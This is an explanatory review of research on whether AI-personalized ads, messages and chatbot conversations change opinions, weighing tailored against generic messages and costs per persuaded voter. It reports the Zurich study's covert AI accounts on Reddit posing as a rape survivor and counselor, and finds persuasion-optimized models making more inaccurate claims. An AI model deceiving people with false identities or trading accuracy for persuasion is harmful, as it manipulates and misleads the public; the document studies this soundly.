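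Changes of opinion are much harder to observe. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomly assigned Florida ZIP codes to receive Democratic ads on Facebook and Instagram before the 2018 elections. People saw the ads more than 1.1 million times. The estimated effect on the Democratic vote share was −0.04 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.85, so the true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 1.6. An experiment of this size can't detect a gain of one point, so a campaign or covert propagandist is unlikely to be able to use votes to choose among 40 variants.

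### When clicks favor the wrong message

A sender who can't observe persuasion may choose the ad with the most clicks and hope that it is also persuasive. If the sender tests 100 ads and measures clicks accurately, the winner will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average in clicks. Its expected advantage in persuasion, also in standard deviations, is 2.5 times the correlation between clicks and persuasion. A correlation of 0.2 gives an expected advantage of half a standard deviation, and a correlation of zero gives none. If the correlation is negative, the winner is expected to be less persuasive than the average ad.

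The correlation between engagement and persuasion can easily be low. An ad that says "You won't believe what we found in this river" gets clicks by withholding information, while one that states how much rubbish a charity removed may convince people who never click. Outrage can also count as success, because Meta's goal for engagement includes comments, even angry ones. Bad feedback can lower an ad's quality score, but the sender may still conclude from the high engagement that the message works.

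Tucker (2012), in *Ad Virality and Ad Persuasiveness*, measured how persuasive 400 video ads were by showing them to half of 24,000 consumers and an unrelated video to the other half. Ads were on average about 10 percent less persuasive for every million views they had received. The exception was ads that also drew many comments, which Tucker found had attracted viewers through humor or visual appeal instead of outrage.

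Evidence from politics supports the same conclusion, though it is weaker. Swayable's *Viral Political Ads May Not Be As Persuasive As You Think* reports a test on 10,000 people that found no correlation between engagement and opinion change. Swayable sells tests of opinion change, so it has a commercial interest in this result. Campaigns & Elections' *Are Your Digital Ads Persuading?* describes an experiment by strategists at Harmony Labs in which widely viewed videos were not necessarily persuasive and sometimes seemed less so.

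The delivery algorithm can make the problem worse. If a campaign asks for engagement, the algorithm may show its ads to people who already agree, because they are more likely to respond. Clicks then rise even though few viewers needed persuading. This matters less when the campaign wants something from its supporters. Barrett and McGregor point out in *No Better Than Soup?* (2025) that many campaign ads aim to collect email addresses or donations, which are much easier to count than changed minds.

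### Why fraud has less of this problem

A fraudster wants payments and can see them arrive. He also needs a control group less than the river charity does, because hardly anyone would pay a fake shop without having seen its ads or messages.

Payments are rare, so a scammer may have to start by counting clicks or replies. But he can drop a message that brings in many clicks and no money, whereas a propagandist may never find out that a popular message changed no minds. In principle, a fake shop could also report its sales to the platform as a real one does, and the delivery algorithm would then show its ads to more people who are likely to pay.

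There is better evidence that dishonest advertisers choose their audiences themselves. *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023) found that these advertisers used Facebook's age targeting to show scams and clickbait to older users. Earlier research suggests that older users may be more susceptible to such content.

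## Do messages written for a person's profile persuade better?

A live ad test mixes the effect of a message with the effect of the platform's choice of viewers. Survey experiments avoid this problem by assigning messages to readers at random. In the largest of these experiments with language models, messages tailored to a person's profile changed opinions no more than a good message written for everyone. Researchers have found gains mostly in how people rate ads. A message tailored to the wrong profile can do worse than an untailored one.

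### Choosing among tested ads

The clearest gain from tailoring messages comes from an experiment that used no language model. MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* describes the experiment, which Ben Tappin, David Rand and colleagues published in 2023. They made video ads for two campaigns, one about a US immigration bill and one about universal basic income. In the first phase, more than 23,000 people either watched one of the ads or read only basic information about the policy. The researchers then used a machine-learning model to identify from participants' answers which ad was most effective on which kind of person.

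In the second phase, the researchers randomly split another 5,000 people into four groups. One read the basic information, one saw a random ad, and one saw the ad that had done best overall. In the fourth, each person saw the ad that the model picked for them. Choosing ads by a single characteristic, such as party, was up to 70 percent more effective than showing everyone the best ad. If the best ad raised support by 3 points, the targeted ads could raise it by up to about 5. Using up to four characteristics, including age and moral values, was no more effective than using one.

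This comparison is demanding because a sender who has tested several ads would otherwise use the winner. The second phase measured the ads again, so the winner's curse did not inflate the gain. But the benefit differed a lot between the two policies and was smaller still in a second experiment about a less common kind of campaign. Rand summed up targeting as "clearly not mind control".

The researchers needed 23,000 people to learn which ad suited whom. A language model could in theory skip this step by reading a person's profile and writing a suitable message. The later studies tested whether this works.

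### Ads matched to personality

Some of the first experiments matched ads to the "Big Five" personality traits: openness to new experiences, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had early OpenAI models write such ads and tested them on 1,788 people in total. In the first experiment, 120 people compared pairs of iPhone ads, such as one for "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic" and one for someone "reserved and quiet". The more extraverted people were, the more they preferred the extraverted ad. The ads matched to openness and conscientiousness showed the same pattern, but those matched to agreeableness did not.

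Across all the experiments, 20 of 33 tests showed a statistically significant benefit from matching. Many of these tests used the same people or the same ads, so their results are not independent. Most also compared matched ads only with mismatched ones, such as ads for introverts shown to extraverts, so an ordinary ad might have done as well as a matched one.

Only the last experiment compared tailored ads with generic ones. Its 297 participants had taken a personality test for the researchers six to nine months earlier, and ChatGPT wrote each of them an ad based on the trait on which their score was most unusual. For a weekend in Rome, people shown the tailored ad first gave it a rating 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than others gave the generic ad. They were also willing to spend $117 more, although the true difference could be anything from about $5 to $230. For Nike sneakers,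 neither difference was statistically significant.

The generic ads were also a weak baseline. Their whole prompt was "Write a short ad for a weekend getaway to Rome", and the result listed the usual sights. The tailored prompts gave the model a theme, such as nightlife for extraverts or a trip without plans for disorganized people. Some of these ads might have appealed to people more than the list of sights did, whatever their personality.

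Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, studied real political ads from Facebook in Britain. A model scored each ad for how much it should appeal to people high in openness, and participants rated its persuasiveness from 1 to 5. The researchers then calculated the mismatch between ad and reader:

mismatch = |reader's openness − ad's openness|

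For every standard deviation of mismatch, ratings of the original ads fell by 0.07 or 0.08 standard deviations. When GPT-3 rewrote the ads for people high or low in openness, the effect was 0.01 and just missed statistical significance. With ChatGPT it was 0.03, which is statistically significant but tiny. None of the four experiments included a generic ad for comparison.

Simchon and colleagues argue that small effects matter at scale. In their simulation, matching would persuade an extra 2,490 of every 100,000 people. But the simulation counts people as persuaded if they rate an ad above the midpoint of the scale. People may find an ad persuasive because they already agree with it, so the figure is not an estimate of changed votes.

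In *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), the results depended on the trait. In its personality experiment, run in 2024 or earlier with GPT-3.5, 400 participants rated one-line ads for a fictional phone. People high in openness rated the ad written for them at 4.14 out of 5, while other people gave it 3.71. Neurotic people rated the ad written for them slightly lower than others did, though chance could explain this. The openness result is less convincing than it looks, because open people may like ads for new phones more. Participants rated only the ads assigned to them, so the result compares different kinds of readers of the same ad.

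Where personality matching works, telling people about it may not protect them. Matz and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the ads to suit particular personalities, and found no significant change in their preferences. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested pop-up warnings in three studies of political ads and found that the warnings did not eliminate the advantage of targeted ads.

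### Political messages written from profile data

The largest of these experiments with a language model measured opinions instead of ratings. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), 8,587 Americans reported up to ten facts about themselves, such as age, occupation, religion and party. GPT-4 then wrote most of them a 200-word argument on one of four political issues.

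The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first got a message based on one to nine of their own characteristics, the second got one based on false characteristics, the third got a generic message, and the control group got no message. The researchers instructed GPT-4 not to mention the characteristics it used. The table shows how far each kind of message moved opinion, in percentage points relative to the control group.

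| Issue | Tailored | Generic | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

On average, the tailored messages did 1.4 points worse than the generic ones, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.226). The p-value implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 3.6 points worse to 0.9 points better, so a large benefit from tailoring is unlikely. Each additional characteristic used to tailor a message added 0.13 points, which was not significantly different from zero.

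The average of the tailored and wrongly tailored results is about 4.0 points, 2.2 less than the generic result. Messages that reached the right reader scored about 0.9 points above that average, and those that reached the wrong one scored about as far below it. By this rough estimate, tailoring seems to have slightly improved the fit between message and reader but weakened the message itself. For example, a message meant for a religious nurse may cover faith and hospitals in its 200 words and leave out the best reason to support NATO.

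Hackenburg and Margetts offer similar explanations. Which arguments persuade best may depend little on who is reading, or GPT-4 may have wrong or stereotyped ideas of what particular groups believe. They did find that tailored messages persuaded people aged 46 and over more than younger people. This was one of several subgroup comparisons, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

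Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, reached the same conclusion with a different design. In May 2024, they had GPT-4 argue against participants' views on immigration (1,862 people) or on what schools should teach (1,819 people). Some participants read a generic message and others read one tailored to their background and politics. The AI messages generally moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 points, and tailoring made no clear difference. The experiments could reliably detect a difference of about 1.5 to 2 points between tailored and generic messages, so they could have missed a smaller one.

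The researchers also had a model summarize every argument in one sentence and compared the summaries. The tailored and generic messages differed in wording but made largely the same arguments. Argyle and colleagues wanted this because it isolates the effect of customizing the presentation. But as a result, they barely tested the more promising kind of tailoring, which gives different people different reasons. For example, a farmer and a city tenant might support the same immigration policy for very different reasons.

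### Donation appeals in 2026

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) used a newer model, GPT-4.5, and measured donations. Participants received a 10-cent bonus, which they could keep or divide among six cancer charities. They saw one short social media post for each charity. A person had written three of the posts, and GPT-4.5 had written the other three. Each set of three contained one generic post, one tailored to the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and one tailored to the wrong profile.

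In the first study, with 658 people, tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones. In the second, with 642 people, tailored posts received 13.7 percent of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1 percent for generic posts and 11.0 percent for wrongly tailored ones. The gain over generic posts was statistically significant (p = 0.010) but amounted to about a quarter of a cent per post.

Both studies used the same posts from the model but different human writers. In the first study, the writers were students and researchers who had to write for many kinds of people. In the second, they were ordinary Americans writing for people like themselves, with a $10 prize for each of the ten best posts. Caffier and colleagues think the second group's better knowledge of its audience explains the gain. In the second study, participants' ratings of persuasiveness on a scale from 1 to 7 fit this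 explanation.

| Writer | Generic | Tailored | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 4.94 | 4.93 | 4.55 |
| Ordinary Americans | 4.40 | 4.53 | 4.44 |

Tailoring didn't improve the ratings of the model's posts, and tailoring them to the wrong profile clearly lowered their ratings. Among the human posts, none of the differences was statistically significant. The donation results are less clear, because the benefit of tailoring didn't differ significantly between human and AI posts. But the study is at best weak evidence that the model can tailor an appeal successfully. The model's generic posts also got better ratings than the tailored posts written by people who belonged to the target group.

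Participants saw all six posts on one page and divided a fixed sum among the charities and themselves. This makes small preferences easier to detect than in a real news feed, where people see one appeal at a time and spend their own money.

### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers compare tailored messages with. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, tailored messages about NATO were 4.7 points more persuasive than wrongly tailored ones but 2.8 points less persuasive than generic ones. Without the generic group, the experiment would have appeared to show that personalization works. Simchon and colleagues' experiments and most of those by Matz and colleagues had no generic group. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that comparing only matched and mismatched messages cannot show whether a match helps or a mismatch hurts.

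How well tailored messages compare also depends on the quality of the generic message. The generic ad for Rome came from a one-line prompt, while Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 to act as a persuasion expert and choose its arguments strategically. Tappin and colleagues used the message that won a large test, as a sender who tests messages would. Tailored messages that are only as persuasive as an untested generic message would probably do worse than a generic message chosen this way.

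Yet the experiment with the toughest comparison found a gain. One likely reason is that Tappin and colleagues chose ads based on how people with similar profiles had responded to them, while the language models wrote messages based on assumptions about what such people want. The experiments also differed in their issues and formats, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

Studies also differ in what they measured. People may rate a message highly because it sounds like them, without changing their minds or behavior. In one preregistered experiment by Matz and colleagues, 320 people each saw only one iPhone ad and one climate speech. They rated messages that matched their profile as more effective, but were not significantly more willing to pay for the phone or donate to the politician. Simchon and colleagues defend the use of ratings by citing a meta-analysis that found a correlation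 of 0.41 between rated persuasiveness and attitudes or intentions, though a correlation of that size explains only about 17 percent of the variation.

Nearly all of these experiments also used true profiles that participants had provided themselves. Advertisers and propagandists usually have to guess, and guesses about personality can be poor, as SCL's staff suspected theirs were. Suppose a correct profile makes a message 1 point more persuasive than a generic one, and a wrong profile makes it 3 points less persuasive, which is about the loss Hackenburg and Margetts measured. Tailoring then helps on average only if the sender guesses correctly more than three times in four. Real mistakes may reduce persuasion less, because a sender rarely gets everything wrong at once, whereas Caffier and colleagues' wrong profiles reversed a person's gender, politics and religiosity together.

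### The case for personalization

In a letter to the journal, Jake Teeny and Sandra Matz objected to the conclusions people drew from Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment. They argued that researchers should ask when AI personalization works instead of whether it does. They thought that GPT-4 had not tailored the messages enough and that basic demographics were a poor substitute for psychological traits.

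Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agreed with the first point. Participants who got a tailored message were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than those who got a generic one to think their message would appeal most to someone somewhat like them. But they rejected the second point, because party, age and race strongly influence political opinions, and campaigns have this information but rarely know voters' personalities. Tappin's results support them, since a single characteristic such as party can be enough to choose a better ad.

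Older evidence supports Teeny and Matz. Simchon and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues of 702 tests of messages matched to people's motivations. It found an average correlation of 0.17 between matching and persuasion, which is modest but not negligible. Matz and colleagues mention a concern that the methods of such studies contributed to the strength of the findings, and they designed their own experiments partly in response.

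Researchers have done only limited tests of Teeny and Matz's proposed conditions with language models. Ads tailored to psychological traits beat a generic ad for one of two products. When Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT a fuller personality profile in 2023, it wrote separate sentences for the person's openness, extraversion and conscientiousness, so they used one trait per person instead. GPT-4.5 wrote much better, but readers still liked its tailored appeals no more than its generic ones.

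Models have improved a lot since then, and none of these experiments used the best ones available in late 2026. A stronger model might identify which argument matters to a particular person and when a general argument would work better. But it would still be limited to the information the sender has, and a person's age and party may be weak predictors of which argument will persuade her.

A more promising approach would combine both methods. A language model could write 40 different arguments, and the sender could measure how each kind of person responds before deciding who gets which one. This would replace the model's assumptions with data, as Tappin and colleagues did, but it would require thousands of responses and a good measure of persuasion.

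### The Reddit experiment

In the best-known field test of AI personalization, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview between November 2024 and March 2025. Users of this Reddit forum post an opinion and ask others to argue against it. Those who change their minds give the successful commenter a "delta", so the forum has its own measure of persuasion.

The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments of three kinds. Some were generic replies to the post. For others, a second model guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history, and the first model used those guesses to tailor its reply. The rest came from a model trained on earlier comments that had earned deltas. Some accounts used invented identities, including those of a rape survivor, a trauma counselor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

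According to the researchers' draft, tailored comments earned a delta in about 18 percent of cases, generic ones in 17 percent, and those from the specially trained model in 9 percent, compared with about 3 percent for human commenters. The comparison between tailored and generic comments matters most here, although news reports focused on the larger gap between AI and humans. Even if each group contained 160 discussions, chance alone would often produce a gap of 4 points, so a 1-point gap is no evidence that the profiles helped, though it doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

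Unlike most survey experiments, this one used guessed profiles and real arguments between people who did not know they were in a study. This made it more realistic but also unethical, because the users hadn't consented and the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. After the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, users were outraged and Reddit announced legal demands. The university's ethics committee warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish the results, so the draft never went through peer review, which might have settled questions about its methods.

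The comparison with human commenters is especially doubtful. Many people on the forum write a quick question or a joke without trying hard to win a delta, while the AI accounts always tried to persuade. The accounts could also lie about their experiences, which honest commenters could not do. A reader might change her mind because a supposed rape survivor disagreed with her. Forum users also invite others to change their minds, so the rates probably don't apply to people scrolling through a news feed.

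### Are AI messages more persuasive than human ones?

Controlled experiments show a much smaller gap between models and people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, the models were 0.02 standard deviations more persuasive than humans, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. The results varied far more than chance would explain. A statistical model that included the AI model, the subject and the format accounted for most of this variation, but it estimated six numbers from only 12 results, so the patterns could be spurious.

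The meta-analysis covers research up to May 2025, and several of its studies used GPT-3. Newer models seem to do better. In a second experiment by Meguellati and colleagues, with 800 participants, 59 percent preferred an AI-made phone ad to a human-made one. The researchers generated ad texts with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4, and one of the researchers chose the version to test. Each of the four conditions used a single pair of ads, so the result depends on only eight ads. In the second study by Caffier and colleagues, AI posts also did better, receiving 13.3 percent of the bonus, compared with 10.5 percent for posts by ordinary Americans.

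None of these advantages required knowing anything about the reader. For now, a sender probably gains more by having a language model write a good message for everyone than by giving it a profile. Only one of the seven studies in the meta-analysis personalized its messages, and it did so in live debates, where the model could also respond to what people said.

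## Do conversations that adapt to the person persuade better?

An advertiser has to guess what readers will object to, but a chatbot can learn a person's objections from their replies and adapt several times within one conversation. Suppose the river charity's chatbot asks a subscriber for a gift, and she answers that the council should pay for cleaning the river. The chatbot can explain what the council does and doesn't pay for. If she then writes that she once gave to a similar charity and never heard back, it can offer her a report on how last year's gifts were spent.

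It does this without running a test. The chatbot sends only one reply at each point, so nobody learns how she would have reacted to another. But the charity learns far more from her written objections than it would from clicks.

In the largest experiments, conversations with a language model changed opinions more than written messages did. Personal data added little to this advantage. Outside experiments, getting people to talk to a political chatbot is hard.

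### Conversations compared with written messages

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report three experiments with 76,977 British adults, in which 19 language models argued with participants about 707 political issues. People rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with an opinion, explained their view in writing, and then talked with a model that tried to change it. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could stop after two turns and still get paid, but they stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes.

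Other participants read a 200-word message from the same model instead. GPT-4o moved opinion 2.9 points further in conversation than with the message (41 percent more), and GPT-4.5 moved it 3.6 points further (52 percent more). That works out to about 7 points for the messages and about 10 for the conversations. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained. The abstract of the version in Science, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), gives the same main figures as the preprint.

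The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from adapting to the person. People in the conversations also spent more time on the issue than the minute or so it takes to read 200 words, and they probably saw more arguments. A cleaner test would give some participants a transcript of someone else's conversation, with the same length and content but with arguments that address another person's objections.

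By contrast, Argyle and colleagues found that interactive messages meant to make people think harder about an issue were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Their experiments were much smaller, but probably still large enough to detect a gap of 3 points. Persuasiveness may therefore depend on the kind of conversation.

Conversations can also shift views of candidates, though usually by less. In an experiment published in Nature, more than 2,000 Americans chatted with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her in about six minutes (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). David Rand, who worked on this experiment and Hackenburg's, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign ads.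 The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* reports that roughly a third of the effect lasted a month, and that a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure produced shifts of 10 points or more. As in Swayable's tests of campaign ads, opinions about famous candidates seem harder to change.

### What made the models persuasive

The table shows how many percentage points several changes added to the persuasive effect in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points.

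| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Reward model picks each reply, open models | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Reward model picks each reply, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Personal data | 0.4 |

The researchers tried three ways of using personal data. In the simplest, they gave the model the person's initial rating and written explanation before the conversation. In the other two, they trained either the model or a reward model on data that also included facts such as age, education and party. Personalization added 0.43 points on average (95 percent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no more than 1 point with any method in any experiment.

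Adapting to a person may still help. Models without personal data could still read everything people wrote during the conversation, so the experiment measured only what a sender gains from knowing more in advance. That gain is small even when the sender knows the person's actual opinion and her reasons for it, which few advertisers do.

The results for different styles of argument also suggest that adaptation matters less than expected. The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight instructions. The most successful, which told the model to present many facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing and moral reframing, which both depend heavily on the listener, did worse than that basic instruction. In deep canvassing, a technique from door-to-door campaigning, the persuader first draws out the other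 person's views. Moral reframing fits the argument to the person's values.

Models were more persuasive under the instructions that led them to make more factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. The researchers didn't vary the number of claims separately from the instructions, so other differences between the conversations could explain part of this association.

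### Choosing each reply with a reward model

Most of the chatbots in these experiments sent the first reply they wrote. Others wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn, and a reward model selected the one to send. Hackenburg and colleagues had trained the reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a person's opinion would change, given the conversation so far. Like a contextual bandit, it selected each reply based on what had worked on thousands of other people.

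For open models, which anyone can download and modify, this added 2.3 points. A small Llama model with 8 billion parameters rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it about as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o from August 2024. A sender could therefore build a persuasive chatbot that runs on a laptop, without the safeguards of companies such as OpenAI. But someone first has to collect tens of thousands of conversations and measure how each person's opinion changed, which is much harder than downloading the model.

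Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, and in one of the two experiments they gained nothing. The researchers suspect that these models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less to choose from.

Training open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations worked less well than selecting for persuasiveness. The training increased persuasion by only 0.3 points, which could be due to chance.

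### More persuasive and less accurate

A second language model, with access to web search, checked 466,769 claims from the conversations and rated 81 percent of them accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

The changes that made models more persuasive mostly also made them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the share of accurate claims dropped from 78 to 62 percent. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but about 13 points less accurate. Selecting replies with the reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 points.

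The false claims themselves probably did not persuade people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims than under the ordinary instruction to use facts, but it was no more persuasive. More likely, a model that has to produce 25 facts in nine minutes runs out of true ones and starts making false claims.

A sender who selects only for persuasion also ends up with more inaccurate claims. Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations with real people that it predicted would be most persuasive, without using those conversations' own results. These conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. About 30 percent of the claims in them were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent in the average conversation. El and Zou found the same drift toward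 inaccuracy with simulated audiences.

### The debate experiment

The best-known evidence for using personal data in conversations comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 Americans debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued for a randomly assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. The debates lasted ten minutes, with an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion.

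Participants who debated GPT-4 when it had personal data about them had 81 percent higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterward than those who debated a human without such data. The widely quoted figure that GPT-4 was more persuasive 64 percent of the time comes from this result, since odds of 1.81 to 1 equal a 64 percent chance. That figure leaves out cases where the two were equally persuasive. Without personal data, GPT-4 did not differ significantly from humans (22 percent higher odds, p = 0.30), and humans did no better when they had the data.

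Comparing GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it tests the effect of personalization. The estimates imply that the data raised the odds of greater agreement by about 49 percent. But each of these groups contained only 150 people, and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.04). Small studies that find a significant effect also tend to overestimate it (the winner's curse), so the true benefit is probably smaller. Hackenburg and colleagues had many times as many participants, so their estimate deserves much more weight.

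The debates also differed from Hackenburg's conversations in ways that could make personal data more useful. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so its choice of argument mattered more than it did for Hackenburg's models, which could make many arguments. Participants defended an assigned side, so their messages revealed less about what they really thought. If someone is assigned to argue for school uniforms, her age and politics may be better clues to her opinion than anything she writes.

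In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, people tended to move toward the side they had been told to defend. Part of the apparent advantage of personalized arguments may be that they prevented this shift. Salvi and colleagues found no clear difference in writing style between GPT-4's debates with and without the data, and suspect that GPT-4 raised different issues when it had the data. That would fit the idea that tailoring works better when it changes the reasons a person hears than when it changes only the wording.

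### Heart rate and pupil size

A chatbot could also adapt to signals that people don't know they are sending. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual reality headset with sensors for heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion the person held. In two of them, the model received data on how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied since its last message. Participants learned about the sensing only after the first two conversations.

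Before they knew about the sensor data, participants rated the chatbot as more persuasive when it had the data, at 3.75 on a seven-point scale compared with 2.33 without it. Across all four conversations, their opinions moved 0.57 points further toward the chatbot's position when it had the data. Opinions moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the data and 12 of 46 without it.

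These differences are large, but the experiment doesn't show that the sensor data caused them. Whenever the model received the data, it also received instructions to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt. These instructions might have made it more persuasive even with random data. In an earlier check, judges almost never noticed emotional adaptation unless the model had both the data and the instructions. This shows that the data changed the replies, but not that it made them more persuasive. The model also asked fewer questions when sensing was on. That alone may explain the differences, because replies with more statements and fewer questions present more of the argument.

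With 24 people, the true effect on opinion could be anywhere from almost nothing to about a full point. The gap in ratings shrank to 0.33 points after participants learned about the sensing, but they were always told halfway through the session, so they may have grown tired of arguing. Giving the model the same instructions with another person's heart rate would be a simple way to isolate the value of the signals. If that worked equally well, a sender would have no reason to use sensors.

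### Newer models compared with campaign ads

A conversation can be more persuasive than a short text but no more persuasive than what campaigns already use. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared conversations with videos in two experiments on 10,417 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as persuasive as a three-minute video of a teacher talking about undocumented students, both immediately and five weeks later. In the second, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds.

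Newer models did better. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people. In August 2025, conversations with four of the models increased support for giving undocumented immigrants in-state college tuition by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign ad. On the minimum wage, the conversations increased support by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for the ad. The ad figure comes from the researchers' 2025 study, adjusted for differences between the two studies' participants, because a technical fault replaced the ad with a blank page in the new study.

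Chen, Kalla and Le credit the progress to better models, but the conversations had changed too. The median chatbot in the newer experiment wrote 614 words, more than twice as many as in either 2025 experiment. The 2025 prompts also drew heavily on canvassers' training materials, with advice on listening and building rapport. Hackenburg and colleagues found that deep canvassing made models less persuasive, so an old model with the new prompt might also have beaten the ads.

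In November 2025, the researchers tested four models on people who disagreed with the position the model defended. The table shows how many percentage points support for that position rose when the researchers only told the model to persuade, and when they used Hackenburg's instruction to rely on facts and evidence.

| Model | Plain instruction | Facts and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
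| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Claude was the most persuasive model overall and Grok the least. The instruction that worked best for Hackenburg cut GPT-5's persuasive effect almost in half, and it had also made GPT-4.1 less persuasive in August. A sender can't assume that the best prompt for one model will work on another, just as campaigns can't assume that what made ads persuasive in the last election will work in the next.

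The researchers also had a model rate the use of ten strategies in 4,790 conversations. Suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, was associated with the largest changes of opinion, while citing sources and numbers made almost no difference. The changes of opinion may have led to the suggestions, because a chatbot is more likely to suggest a phone call to someone it has already persuaded.

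### Knowing that it is a machine

Telling people that they are talking to an AI doesn't seem to protect them much. In the first 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, half the chatbots claimed to be human and half said they were AI, and the two groups were equally persuasive. In the debates of Salvi and colleagues, about three in four participants who faced GPT-4 recognized it as an AI, and people who thought their opponent was an AI moved further toward its position. They may have found it easier to concede a point to a machine, or they may have guessed that their opponent was an AI because it argued so well.

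DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held. Warning people that the model was biased against their party reduced the conversation's corrective effect by 28 percent. Because these conversations corrected errors, the warning made people less likely to accept something true. The experiment doesn't show whether it would help them reject something false.

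### What a persuaded voter costs

In all these experiments, people had agreed to take part, usually for money, whereas a campaign first has to get voters to talk to its chatbot. Chen and colleagues tried this in 2025 and estimated what it costs to persuade one person.

The researchers spent $199.74 on Meta ads inviting people to chat, which led to 55 conversations. Each conversation cost $3.68, including the cost of running the model. They assumed that a conversation has a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, or one persuaded person for every 20 conversations. That works out to about $74 per persuaded person. Offering people a dollar to chat lowered this to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific lowered it to $48. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) gives the range in the published version as $48 to $75.

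Persuading one person through traditional advertising costs an estimated $100. According to campaign professionals, one view of an unskippable YouTube ad cost about 5 cents during the 2024 election. The researchers assumed that the ad would have the same lasting effect of 5 points in a survey, but that only 1 percent of that effect would remain in real life, where people may look away. At that rate, the ad persuades one person per 2,000 views.

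The chatbots look cheaper than ads mainly because Chen and colleagues discounted only the ads' effect, and they acknowledge that this treatment is uneven. They asked 12 experts how much of an ad's effect would remain outside a survey and used the lowest answer. The median answer, 14 percent, would put the cost of advertising at about $7 per persuaded person. Even if only a little over 2 percent remained, ads would be cheaper than any of the three ways of recruiting people to chat. The comparison also counts people who changed their view of a policy, few of whom would have changed their vote.

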